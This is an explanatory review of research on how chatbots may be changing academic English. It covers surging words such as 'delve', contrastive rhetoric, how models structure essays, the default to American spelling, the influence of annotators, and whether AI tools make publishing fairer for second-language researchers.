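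*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. Of the 14,484 common words tested, 796 surged after 2022, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then fell. The surging words include "underscore" and "establish", and the declining ones include "good" and "happen". Together, the 1,066 affected words make up 7% of the common words tested. Bekkerman and colleagues call the affected vocabulary negligible beside the tens of millions of different words in their collection, but most of the words in that larger total must be very rare.

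Bekkerman and colleagues also measured how much the vocabulary of randomly chosen papers overlapped. The overlap grew in computer science but not in physics or mathematics. Its growth in computer science was nearly constant from 2015 and slowed slightly after 2021. They attribute the growth to the field's increasing concentration on topics such as deep learning. Computer scientists were also adopting a standard layout long before chatbots. The share of papers with an abstract, introduction, related work, conclusion and references in that order rose from 25% in 2015 to 55% in 2025, with no break in the trend when ChatGPT appeared.

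In the health and life sciences, papers seemed to become alike much faster after 2022. Most of this acceleration disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about licences, data sharing and authors' contributions, which journals increasingly require. At CHI, shared phrasing seemed to fall in the latest years until Kosch and colleagues removed the publisher's copyright notices. Abstracts contain little of this kind of text, but full papers can give badly misleading results if researchers don't remove it first.

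### Did AI cause the changes?

AI almost certainly caused the change in vocabulary. The surge began soon after ChatGPT's release. It was strongest in computer science and weakest in mathematics, the same fields where Cong and Zhu found the most and least use of GPT. At CHI, "delve" became about nine times as common between 2022 and 2024. The word also became more common in papers that never mentioned language models, so quotations from chatbots don't fully explain the increase.

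Chatbot vocabulary has also surged outside English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applied Holzwarth and colleagues' method to abstracts written in Korean and estimated that AI had influenced 42% of them in 2025 and 72% in 2026. The English abstracts of the same articles had changed a year earlier. The Korean abstracts are not converging on US English, so a surge in chatbot vocabulary is not enough to show that English papers are.

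The case that AI has made papers more alike is weaker, because much of the change began before AI writing tools were widely used. Computer-science papers had been growing more similar since at least 2015, and even before 2023, writers' first languages had become harder to identify from their papers. Machine translation, grammar checkers, paid editing and a narrower range of topics may all have contributed, but none of the studies separates their effects.

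AI tools could still have sped up a trend that began before them. Sourati and colleagues found this pattern in the complexity of computer-science abstracts. The result from Filimonovic and colleagues also suggests that AI had some effect, because the gap between flagged and unflagged papers was stable from 2021 to 2022 and widened only afterwards. However, the added similarity was only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

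That figure may already be out of date. It comes from papers published up to 2024, and the share of biomedical abstracts with signs of AI rose from 31% that year to 68% in December 2025. Repeating the study with the same keywords would not work well, because "delve" had returned to its old frequency at CHI by 2026 and several other marker words had declined. Filimonovic and colleagues suggest using cases where institutions gave their researchers AI tools on a known date. Comparing the same authors' papers before and after that date, with authors elsewhere as a control group, would give much better evidence of whether the tools changed their English.

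## Do the tools change how an argument is arranged?

Studies of published papers mostly count words or compare embeddings, and neither method shows much about the order in which an author makes a case. An editor could move a paper's conclusion to its first paragraph without changing its vocabulary or topic. Critics suspect that AI tools make this kind of change, replacing other traditions' ways of arguing with an American one. That could happen only if writers from different traditions already arrange their arguments differently, and linguists have disagreed for sixty years about whether they do.

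### Kaplan's straight line and spiral

The dispute began in American classrooms, where foreign students who had mastered English grammar still got their papers back with comments such as "Lacks organization". In *Cultural thought patterns in intercultural education*, Kaplan (1966) proposed that these students were following the rhetoric of their own cultures, which American readers did not expect.

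According to Kaplan, an English expository paragraph usually moves in a straight line from a topic statement to the examples that support it. He claimed that Arabic writers build paragraphs from parallel statements joined by words such as "and" and "but", and that "Oriental" writers, by which he meant Chinese and Korean ones, circle around a subject without addressing it directly. He also thought that French and Spanish writers digress more freely than English ones. He drew a diagram of each pattern, including a straight line for English and a spiral for "Oriental" writing.

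Kaplan's evidence was thin. He collected about 700 compositions by foreign students and kept 598, but did not report how many fitted the pattern he assigned to their group. His example of the spiral pattern is one short essay by a Korean student, who defined college, moved on to civilisation, and concluded that the importance of college education was too obvious to mention. Kaplan acknowledged that this student's English was weaker than that of the others he quoted. His example of English writing came from the Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay. Most learners' class exercises would look disorganised beside Macaulay's prose, whatever the learner's first language.

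Kaplan was more cautious than his diagrams suggest. He wrote that the English sequence was neither better nor worse than others, that the patterns were not mutually exclusive, and that some English writers, such as Ezra Pound, wrote circular paragraphs. He wanted to teach students, who usually stayed only a short time, a form that American universities would accept.

### Who connects the ideas?

In the 1980s, John Hinds compared how much Japanese and English prose rely on the reader to connect ideas. *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric* (Connor, 2002) summarises his distinction between writer-responsible prose, in which the writer supplies transitions and explains how the parts fit together, and reader-responsible prose, in which readers make more of the connections themselves. Hinds associated the first with English and the second with Japanese.

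For example, a writer-responsible text might state that two shops on Mill Road have shut because the bridge closed in May. A reader-responsible text might say in one sentence that the bridge closed in May and in the next that two shops on Mill Road have shut. *The Reader-Writer Responsibility Scale as a Basis for Practice* stresses that Hinds was describing a tendency. The audience also matters, since in any language a chemist writing for other chemists can leave out connections that a textbook would explain.

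### The four-part pattern

The usual evidence for East Asian indirectness is a four-part pattern called *qi-cheng-zhuan-he* in Chinese and *kishotenketsu* in Japanese. *The Rhetorical Organization of Chinese and American students' Expository Essays* (Yang and Cahill, 2008) summarises how scholars of contrastive rhetoric describe it: the first part introduces a situation without a thesis, the second develops it, the third turns to something not directly connected to the main theme, and the fourth concludes. The table shows an invented argument about drought forecasts, arranged first in this pattern and then with the thesis at the start.

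| Paragraph | Four-part plan | Thesis-first plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The weather service sends farmers a drought forecast every April. | The drought forecast should come out earlier, because farmers get it too late to use it. |
| 2 | The forecast has become more accurate, and nearly all farmers now receive it. | Farmers order their seed in March, but the forecast arrives in April. |
| 3 | Farmers order their seed in March. | Accuracy and delivery are not the problem, since both have improved. |
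| 4 | Even a perfect April forecast cannot change what farmers plant, so it should come out earlier. | The weather service should therefore publish the forecast in February. |

The two plans use nearly the same facts to reach the same conclusion, but in the four-part plan the seed orders seem irrelevant until the last paragraph. A reviewer who expects the thesis first might suggest cutting the third paragraph, which contains the main evidence.

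Scholars disagree about what the turn does. *Kishoutenketsu and the 5-Paragraph Essay* places the thesis there. Cahill argued in an earlier article that the turn develops the preceding ideas rather than digressing from them. *A Critical Review of "qi-cheng-zhuan-he" within the Field of Contrastive Rhetoric* (2020) concludes that the whole pattern resembles the English habit of setting out a problem and then its solution. The invented plan fits that description quite well.

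The four-part pattern is also common in East Asian storytelling, as *Fabula* (2026) notes in describing an AI tool for fiction writers, but this does not show that researchers use it in papers. The pattern is not limited to texts in Chinese. Connor describes a comparison of how 14 newspapers in Hong Kong and mainland China reported the same story. Both the Chinese-language and the English-language reports included examples of the pattern, alongside more direct arrangements.

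### Objections to the contrast

Kaplan's critics disputed his view of culture as well as his evidence. Connor recounts that Ruth Spack worried about labelling students by their first language, and that Vivian Zamel objected to treating cultures as "discrete, discontinuous, and predictable". Ryuko Kubota argued that dividing writing into East and West helped present Western writing as superior. A teacher who expects a spiral from a Chinese student may also see one in an essay that the student didn't plan.

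Yang and Cahill tested the contrast by asking American and Chinese university students to write about the impact of individualism on society. They analysed 50 essays from each of four groups, recording where each writer stated the thesis and how often the topic sentence came in the first third of a paragraph.

| Writers | Thesis in first third | Thesis in final third | Thesis only implied | Topic sentence early in paragraph |
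|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, in English | 86% | 6% | 4% | 86% |
| Chinese, in Chinese | 66% | 12% | 18% | 64% |
| Chinese first-years, in English | 66% | 24% | 2% | 57% |
| Chinese third-years, in English | 70% | 20% | 4% | 74% |

Most writers in every group stated their thesis early. Only 12% of the Chinese-language essays had a thesis in the final third, and not all of those necessarily followed the four-part pattern. The Chinese students were still less direct than the Americans, although the difference in thesis placement between the Americans and the third-years was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

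The third-years had taken at least a year of English writing classes, while the first-years had taken none. This probably explains some of the difference in their topic sentences, although the two groups were different people and the first-years were allowed to write shorter essays. The first-years also put the thesis in the final third twice as often as the students who wrote in Chinese (12 essays against 6). That could be chance, but one would not expect it if the first-years had simply carried a Chinese habit into English.

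A smaller study supports the same conclusion. In *The Influence of Chinese Rhetorical Patterns on EFL Writing*, Ji found indirect features in the writing of only a third of 26 Chinese students.

Directness also has a long history in China. Yang and Cahill cite a petition by Li Si, a minister to the first Chinese emperor, which opens, "I think it is wrong to expel the consultants." Modern Chinese writing manuals advise authors to "open the door and see the mountain", an idiom for coming straight to the point, and Yang and Cahill found none that recommended an indirect approach. *Chinese Rhetoric and Writing* describes a manual from 1170 that urged clear and straightforward language. A Chinese author who puts the thesis first may therefore be following a Chinese model.

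### Anglophone patterns before AI

English-language models of writing had also spread long before chatbots. *Conflation of rhetorical traditions* traces Western rhetoric in Chinese writing instruction to the early twentieth century, and argues that it enriched modern Chinese rhetoric alongside other historical influences. *A Review of Contemporary Chinese University Writing (Course) Books* finds that Chinese students' writing blends Chinese and Western features.

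Research funding gave European authors a practical reason to change how they wrote. Connor and her colleagues ran workshops that taught Finnish scientists to write grant proposals in a "Western" style, because the European Union's expectations at the time followed Anglo-American practice. They advised the same scientists to follow Finnish expectations when applying to Finnish agencies. Connor later suspected that a "Eurorhetoric" was emerging, since EU proposal reviewers came from many countries and had many first languages.

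Connor also describes a collection of job application letters from a ten-year period. The letters by Finnish, Flemish and American applicants became more alike over that time. She published this in 2002, so chatbots cannot have caused the change.

### What remains of the claim

Connor accepted much of the criticism but continued to compare cultures. She attributes differences in L2 writing to several causes, including first language, national culture, schooling, academic discipline, type of text, and mismatched expectations between writers and readers. The field later became known as intercultural rhetoric.

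Some differences in professional writing are reasonably well supported. In studies that Connor reviews, Finnish researchers placed their main point later than native English speakers did and wrote less about the text itself, such as announcements of what the next section covers. Finnish grant proposals had the same patterns. Kaplan's scheme doesn't account for this finding because he set aside his only essay by a Finn.

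The type of text also matters. Connor describes a study of business letters in which Hong Kong companies writing in Chinese justified a request before making it, while native English writers made theirs more directly. The study attributed this to the relationship each side expected to have with the other, rather than to anything built into the two languages. Another study found that 20 sales letters from mainland China had a linear structure.

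Groups of writers therefore differ on average in where they put the main point, but the differences vary with the type of text and with training. An author's nationality is weak evidence of how a particular draft is organised, so a researcher has to examine the draft itself to find out whether a tool has rearranged the argument.

### How models arrange their own essays

When language models write an essay from scratch, they favour one arrangement. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same debate questions. The human essays came from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 61 longer forums in *Boston Review*. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, wrote more than 23,000 essays.

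The researchers used a language model to label each paragraph's role, such as thesis, support, concession, rebuttal or proposal. The models they studied were more likely than people to open with a thesis, move into support and end with a proposal. The table shows what followed a supporting paragraph when these models received only the question.

| Next paragraph | *New York Times*: people | *New York Times*: models | *Boston Review*: people | *Boston Review*: models |
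|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| A proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

Part of this gap could come from the number of paragraphs. If an essay has *n* supporting paragraphs in a row and then a proposal, 1/*n* of the transitions out of supporting paragraphs lead to the proposal, which is half when *n* is two and a quarter when *n* is four. A writer who divided the same argument into fewer paragraphs would therefore seem to reach the proposal sooner.

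Asking the models for variety helped only a little. In one condition, the researchers told them to vary their claims, evidence and flow of argument as widely as possible. In another, they gave the models a human contributor's main argument, tone and a short biography. On the *New York Times* questions, the models still wrote about 89% of their paragraphs as argumentation in both conditions, compared with 72% for people, who included more explanation.

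The models' arguments were also more alike in content. In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human contributors' main arguments had no close match among the other contributors' arguments, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene but giving up on total sterility. Two of the nine human contributors argued something similar, while others discussed advertising, religious ritual or differences between cultures. People also supported their claims with specific cases such as Hurricane Sandy, while the models more often referred to what "research indicates".

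The human contributors wrote for American publications, yet they opened with a thesis less often than the models did. In this respect, the models' writing matched the advice in English writing manuals more closely than published American opinion writing does. If an L2 author's paper takes on the same structure, it is not necessarily closer to how American authors write.

Preference training could reinforce the arc. Kim and colleagues also compared human and model essays that made the same main argument. Two reward models favoured the model's essay in every debate. But the essays also differed in wording and evidence, so the arrangement may not be the reason.

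The study tested what models write without a draft to work from. It did not examine L2 writers separately, and Kim and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to research writing.

### Feedback on a writer's draft

A model that only comments on a draft can still lead the author to rearrange it. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 assess 141 literature reviews that L2 graduate students at Canadian universities wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The models and human experts used the same nine criteria, including the logic of the structure, the flow of ideas and the use of connecting words.

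Comments were optional, but the models always wrote one that identified a problem, while the human assessors did not always do so. An author who asks a model about a paper's structure can therefore expect criticism even if the paper is well organised. The models' scores for connecting words also consistently differed from the human scores by more than one point on a ten-point scale. Connecting words help distinguish writer-responsible from reader-responsible prose, so advice about them could change how much work an author leaves to the reader. The scores alone do not show which arrangement the models preferred.

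If a model's output recommends a clear thesis statement near the start, it repeats advice that many L2 writers already receive. Written Accents' *Reader-Writer Responsible*, a page on a George Mason University website, reports that many international students did not understand why their American teachers emphasized an explicit thesis and topic sentences so much. To show that models add to this pressure, researchers would need to count how often models and teachers give such advice on the same drafts.

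Some writers want the tools to change how their argument is arranged. Alifia and Addinna (2026) recorded the screens of ten Indonesian students of English education as they used ChatGPT on their essays. The students used it to plan a structure, reorganise their writing and, in some cases, generate an essay directly.

### Does the order survive correction?

A chatbot that rewrites a whole draft can move paragraphs, which a corrector that works on one sentence at a time cannot do. Experiments on editing offer only hints about whether chatbots rearrange arguments in practice. Grammar correction left "As we know" in place in the Hindi speaker's essay that Uluslu and colleagues examined, but that phrase shows how the writer addresses the reader, not how the argument is ordered. Agarwal and colleagues found that suggestions moved Indian writing toward American writing, but they did not measure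 where writers put their main point.

Researchers do not seem to have directly tested whether correction tools replace other traditions' ways of arranging an argument. A direct test would give a model a draft with a late thesis or a four-part plan and check whether the corrected version keeps that order. The findings on generated essays make such a change plausible when a model writes much of the text. It seems less likely in grammar correction, where the model starts from the author's own order and usually keeps most of the wording.

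A tool could also change how an argument works without moving anything. In the four-part plan about drought forecasts, it could add "However, the forecast comes too late to be useful" to the start of the third paragraph. This would give away the conclusion one paragraph early and state the connection that the author had left for the reader to make. A study that checked only the order of the paragraphs would miss this change.

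### A study that would test it

A good test would use pairs of texts that differ only in the order of their argument. Researchers from China, Finland and the United States could each write a short discussion section twice, once with the main claim at the start and once with it near the end. The experimenters would add the same grammatical errors to both versions, then ask several models to correct only the errors, improve the English, or rewrite the text for publication. Human copyeditors would edit the same texts for comparison.

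One measure would be how far into the text the main claim first appears. If it first appears in sentence 27 of 30 in the original and sentence 3 of 30 in the edited version, its position falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Readers would have to find the claim without knowing who had edited the text, and they should note whether the model moved the original claim or left it in place and added a preview. Yang and Cahill's two readers agreed on 95% of thesis placements, so people can locate a main claim fairly reliably.

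Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how far two orderings agree, would show whether paragraphs had moved:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Here *C* is the number of pairs of paragraphs that keep their order and *D* is the number that reverse it. An unchanged order scores 1. Moving the last of four paragraphs to the front reverses three of the six pairs, so the score is 0. The experimenters would count added transitions and deleted paragraphs separately, because tau does not measure either.

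If the models moved late claims earlier but left early ones in place, their edits would favour the thesis-first arrangement. If they also moved early claims later, the texts would become more alike without converging on that arrangement. If a model rearranged the American authors' late-claim texts as often as the Chinese and Finnish authors' texts, the trigger would probably be the late claim itself rather than other signs that the author was writing in a second language.

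## Do models push writers toward native speakers or toward a style of their own?

Kim and colleagues compared debate essays and found that models opened with a thesis more often than people writing for American publications did, so a writer who picked up that habit from a chatbot would go beyond American practice. Text from language models also has a recurring vocabulary and sentence style, known as the AI register. Writers who accept a model's wording may be moving toward that register, rather than toward the native-speaker style that critics of AI tools usually assume the tools teach.

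### American spelling and vocabulary

The best evidence for a native-speaker target comes from spelling and word choice. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) listed 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms and counted how often each form appeared in six collections of training text. American forms made up 73% to 87% of the spellings and 61% to 75% of the vocabulary. In 21 public datasets for later training, such as sample conversations and human preferences, 76% of the forms were American.

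The researchers also gave ten models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form. On average, every model assigned a lower probability to the British version. This gap was larger after the later training than before it in all five model families tested.

When GPT-4o was asked factual questions in plain English, a classifier labelled 79% of its answers American. When it was asked for British English, the share was still 45%. For StableLM, a model developed in Britain, the share fell only from 74% to 70%. The classifier mislabelled at most about a tenth of American or British news articles, so its errors are unlikely to explain all the remaining American answers.

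However, the classifier has only two labels, American and British. It compares how often short phrases occur in American and British books, then scales the two scores to add up to 100%. A text that resembles neither still counts as one or the other, so the test shows which standard the models' writing is closer to, but not whether they write like Americans.

### Sentences that people write less often

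Language models often use two constructions found in the sentence "The drug lowered blood pressure, demonstrating its effectiveness." "Demonstrating its effectiveness" is a present participial clause, built on an "-ing" verb. "Effectiveness" is a nominalisation, which *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) defines as a noun with an ending such as "-tion", "-ness" or "-ment". A plainer version is "The drug lowered blood pressure, so it works."

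*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an experiment in which models read 500 words by a person and wrote the next 500. Models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often. Versions of Llama without that training wrote more like people, which suggests that much of the style comes from it.

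Newer models have the same habits. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that every model used both constructions more often than humans did in every type of writing, except for Alibaba's Qwen models in creative writing. All the models also used longer words. In academic writing, they split more infinitives ("to clearly show") and joined more words in pairs ("clear and concise").

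Some of these patterns also appear when models revise other people's drafts. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that paraphrased scientific texts had more adverbial clauses and negations, and fewer conjunctions and compounds, than the originals.

Native speakers use all these constructions, and academic prose is full of nominalisations, so a model could be exaggerating ordinary academic English. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) argues that people adjust how densely they pack information to what they expect readers to understand, which models are not generally trained to do. An author who copied the models' habits would write denser prose than most native speakers.

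### Essays that almost never say "I"

Feng (Kevin) Jiang and Ken Hyland compared GPT-4 directly with native speakers, using 145 essays by British students and 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, such as fox hunting and the lottery. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) counted the words that show a writer's attitude to a claim. Hedges such as "perhaps" soften a claim, boosters such as "inevitably" strengthen it, and attitude markers express reactions such as surprise. *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024) counted ways of addressing the reader, including questions, asides and phrases such as "as we can imagine".

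| Uses per 1,000 words | GPT-4 | British students |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| "I", "my" and similar | 0.08 | 3.20 |
| Remarks directed at the reader | 5.40 | 16.99 |

GPT-4 referred to itself as the author six times in 145 essays, and the students did so 250 times. The students may have overdone it, since they used these attitude words far more than published research articles do. But GPT-4 used them less than the articles do, so its impersonal style is not simply that of a professional academic.

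GPT-4 did guide the reader through the structure of its essays. Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, found that it favoured transitions and references to other parts of the text, and Hyland (2026), in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, gives "moreover" and "this essay will" as examples. In studies Connor reviewed, native English speakers wrote more about the text itself than Finns did. GPT-4 therefore relied heavily on one feature associated with English but mostly left out others that British students use.

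Five papers by Jiang and Hyland report a consistent pattern, but all five use the same 290 essays, so they are not independent evidence for it. Two of the papers also differ on whether the model was told that it was "an expert in academic writing" or a competent student. An expert might well avoid "I" more than a student would.

Editing can have a similar effect. When Abdulhai and colleagues had chatbots revise students' essays, the number of pronouns fell by 40% to 60%, while the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each word class by less than 5%.

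### Why models overuse "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched biomedical abstracts for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, which excluded words such as "omicron". They then had GPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept the 21 words that it also overused. In published abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.2 to 14 uses per million words, while GPT-3.5 used it 183 times per million.

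Most training text is secret, so Juzek and Ward checked four large collections of human writing, including Wikipedia and news. The highest rate for "delves" in any of them was 3.2 per million, so GPT-3.5 was probably not just reproducing how often people use the word.

Juzek and Ward suspected that chatbots overuse certain words because of preference training, in which models learn from annotators' choices between answers. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they had two versions of Llama 3.2, one from before this training and one from after it, continue real abstracts. "Underscore" rose from 4 to 125 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51. Of the 32 words that other researchers had identified as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common after the training.

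The two versions also differed in other training, such as learning to follow instructions, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer the overused words. They recruited 400 participants from Africa (90%) and Southeast Asia (10%), because AI companies often hire annotators in poorer countries. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices between pairs of abstracts of similar length. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

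Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made about 19. They also fitted a model that accounts for this, but it appears to test whether 52.4% differs from zero rather than from 50%, which would mean no preference. The paper's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 2.4-point preference could be due to chance. In their earlier study, 201 participants in India showed no clear overall preference for the overused words, and they preferred abstracts without them when the other abstract had "delve" in its first sentence.

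The comparison of the two Llama versions is therefore good evidence that later training produces much of this vocabulary. Whether annotators favoured the words is less certain. As Juzek and Ward argue, even a tiny preference could matter because training can amplify it over many comparisons.

### Did "delve" come from Nigeria?

In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham posted that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. According to TheCable, he also argued that people use such words only in writing, when they "want to sound clever". Many Nigerians replied that they had learned these words at school.

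Alex Hern then proposed an explanation in the *Guardian*. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that African workers had passed it on to the models they helped train. The programmer Simon Willison presented this as a theory in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, but others soon repeated it as fact.

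The evidence that Nigerians use "delve" unusually often is weak. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) examines a large collection of online news and finds "delve into" most often in Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This doesn't directly refute Hern, because news is not business English. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the overused words were especially common, but they had only about a million words for most varieties, too few to compare such rare words reliably.

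In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) tested whether Nigerian annotators influenced models more generally. Scale AI, which supplies annotators, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi compared how often pairs of neighbouring words occurred in the models' output and in samples of Nigerian and American English. Both models were about equally close to the two varieties before the later training, which moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it.

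This result fits Hern's theory, but Chooi only infers that Meta used Scale AI's Nigerian workers. The two language samples also differ in content. The word pairs that best distinguished the American sample include "I was" and "do you", while "of the" and "such as" distinguished the Nigerian one. These look like differences between conversation and formal writing, so Llama 2 may have become more formal without becoming more Nigerian.

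Chooi's counts of "delve" are too small to be conclusive. The Nigerian sample contains five word pairs with "delve", which may represent only two or three uses, since each use normally belongs to two pairs. After training, Llama 3.1 had 12 such pairs and Llama 2 had 7, in samples of similar size. If Nigerian annotators were the main cause of the models' use of "delve", one would expect the Nigerian sample to have more pairs than the models.

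Juzek and Ward's preference experiment cannot settle the matter either, because it had no British or American participants for comparison. They suggest that hurried annotators anywhere might take impressive words as a sign of quality. Ugwuanyi also cites a study in which annotators from several countries said they were constrained by strict instructions based on Western norms. Such constraints would limit how much of the annotators' own English reached the models.

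### African writers taken for machines

The resemblance between AI writing and African English can hurt African writers, whatever caused it. Hern called it "the final indignity" that if AI sounds like African English, then African English sounds like AI. Ugwuanyi objects that this treats sounding African as undesirable, but Hern may have meant that the indignity is to Africans whose writing readers mistake for a machine's.

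In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer Marcus Olang (2025) describes working for days on a proposal and then being asked to rewrite it "with a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. Olang concedes that his prose resembles a chatbot's, with balanced sentences and plenty of linking phrases, but says he learned to write that way at school.

Kenyan pupils of Olang's generation took a forty-minute composition exam that could decide which secondary school they attended. Teachers told them to open with a proverb, use "wow words" and build each paragraph around a topic sentence. Characters in these compositions "strode purposefully" or "trudged wearily" instead of walking. Olang traces this English to colonial administrators and missionaries, and says it became a mark of education after independence.

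His explanation differs from Hern's. He thinks models learned from books, legal documents and academic papers, which use the kind of formal English his teachers held up as an example, so they could have learned it without Kenyan annotators. The linking phrases fit what Jiang and Hyland found in GPT-4's essays. But nobody seems to have compared Kenyan school compositions from before ChatGPT with essays written by models to see how similar they are.

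AI also affects academic English indirectly, because some writers now change their wording to avoid being suspected of using it. Esther Airemionkhale, the Nigerian doctoral researcher in the discussion published by Ugwuanyi and colleagues, rewords sentences containing "delve" or "underscore" in case reviewers think AI wrote them. BusinessDay quotes Farida Adamu, who says she had to "water down" her thesis to stop an AI detector flagging it.

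### A machine accent or a new norm?

Models may be pushing writers toward a native norm, American English, with a few odd habits added. The spelling and vocabulary results support this reading, as does the drift of British authors' abstracts toward American English. Or models may be creating a new norm that native speakers would also have to learn. This reading is supported by the differences between GPT-4's writing and British students' writing, the chatbot revisions that fell outside the range of students' essays, and the falling use of articles among European authors.

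The two readings can both be true, because the evidence for each concerns different features. An Indian author who accepts everything a chatbot suggests will probably end up with American spelling, but also with more nominalisations and fewer hedges than an American colleague would have used unaided.

The surge of chatbot vocabulary in Korean abstracts is harder to classify. It cannot be a move toward native English. However, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* points out that if preference training is done mostly in English, models may overuse translations of the words they overuse in English. Korean authors could then be picking up a machine style that began in English.

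It is too early to call the AI register a norm in the way American English is. Teachers and editors require people to follow a norm, but many readers are suspicious when they see "delve". Hyland warns that marking schemes that reward clarity and coherence could favour machine-written essays, which would put pressure on native speakers too.

The models' register also changes quickly. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Some of the change may come from the method, because GPT-4o mini worked from summaries that GPT-3.5 had written. Even so, a writer who had learned the words typical of GPT-3.5 would already have had a different vocabulary from the newer model's.

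## Do the tools make academic publishing fairer?

Some African writers now reword sentences so that nobody takes them for a chatbot. But many researchers who write English as an L2 gain from AI tools, because they no longer need to hire an editor to correct their English. The argument that this makes publishing fairer has three premises:

1. Publishing in English costs L2 researchers time, money and rejections that have nothing to do with the merit of their research.
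2. Before chatbots, help with English went mostly to researchers who could pay for it or had a willing colleague.
3. AI tools give similar help for little or no money.

Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, and ask journals and universities to allow AI proofreading. If the premises are true, the tools lift part of an unfair burden. But publishing becomes fairer overall only if the burden doesn't return in another form, such as a false accusation of using AI or a reviewer's distrust of polished prose.

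### The cost of working in English

In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists from Bangladesh, Bolivia, Britain, Japan, Nepal, Nigeria, Spain and Ukraine. Each had published at least one paper in English as first author. The table compares native speakers and L2 researchers who had published only one paper in English.

| | Native speakers | L2, countries with moderate English | L2, countries with low English |
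|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read a paper | (baseline) | 47% more | 91% more |
| Time to write a first draft | (baseline) | 51% more | 30% more |
| Had a paper rejected over its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |

The extra reading could take a doctoral student up to 19 working days a year. About 43% of researchers who speak English as a second language said that journals often or always asked them to improve their English during revision, compared with 3.4% of native English speakers.

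The scientists reported these figures themselves. A rejection letter usually gives several reasons, and each respondent had to decide whether English was one of them. A native speaker whose paper was called "badly written" might not count that as a problem with English, which would exaggerate the gap. On the other hand, the survey missed everyone who had given up before publishing anything. The gap in writing time disappeared among experienced researchers, and Amano and colleagues suspect this is partly because the people who struggled most had left research.

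In *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, a survey of Colombian biologists, 43.5% reported rejections or revisions because of their English. The survey had no comparison group, so this figure cannot show whether the biologists fared worse than native English speakers.

### "No one's first language"

In *Academic publishing and the myth of linguistic injustice*, Hyland (2016) disputes the first premise. He argues that academic English is no one's first language. Native speakers pick up syntax at home, but they learn to write papers through years of training, like everyone else. In his view, an author's experience matters more than whether they are a native speaker. Several of the L2 scholars he interviewed in Hong Kong found papers easier to write in English than in their first language, because they had trained in English.

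Hyland also finds little evidence that reviewers reject papers for their language. He describes a study of 29 reviews for the journal *English for Specific Purposes*. All but two commented on language or style, but language alone was never the reason for a rejection. He adds that when reviewers complain about "the English", they often can't follow the argument and don't know how to describe the problem.

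His figures on published papers are less persuasive than they look, because about half of the rise in the L2 share comes from the changing mix of fields. He classified papers in 30 leading journals by the first author's surname and country, and found that the L2 share rose from 38.8% in 2000 to 56.7% in 2011. But physics, where L2 authors were already a large majority, grew from 14% to 40% of the papers. If each field had kept the share of papers it had in 2000, the L2 figure for 2011 would have been about 47.5%.

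Even if the rise is real, L2 authors may still have more trouble getting each paper published, or end up in less prominent journals, as Politzer-Ahles, Holliday and colleagues (2016) replied in *Is linguistic injustice a myth?*. They added that people are bad at recognising their own biases, so reviewers' assurances that they are fair prove little. Hyland responded in *Language myths and publishing mysteries* (2016) by asking for direct evidence instead of speculation.

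Flowerdew (2019), in *The linguistic disadvantage of scholars who write in English*, accepts that native speakers struggle with academic writing too, but says that L2 writers have the same difficulties and some extra ones. A native English speaker starting a first paper already has a feel for the difference between "may" and "must" and only has to learn how the field uses them, while an L2 writer has to learn both. Flowerdew also sees bias in the rules of journals, including the one that published Hyland's article, that tell L2 authors to have a native speaker check their work.

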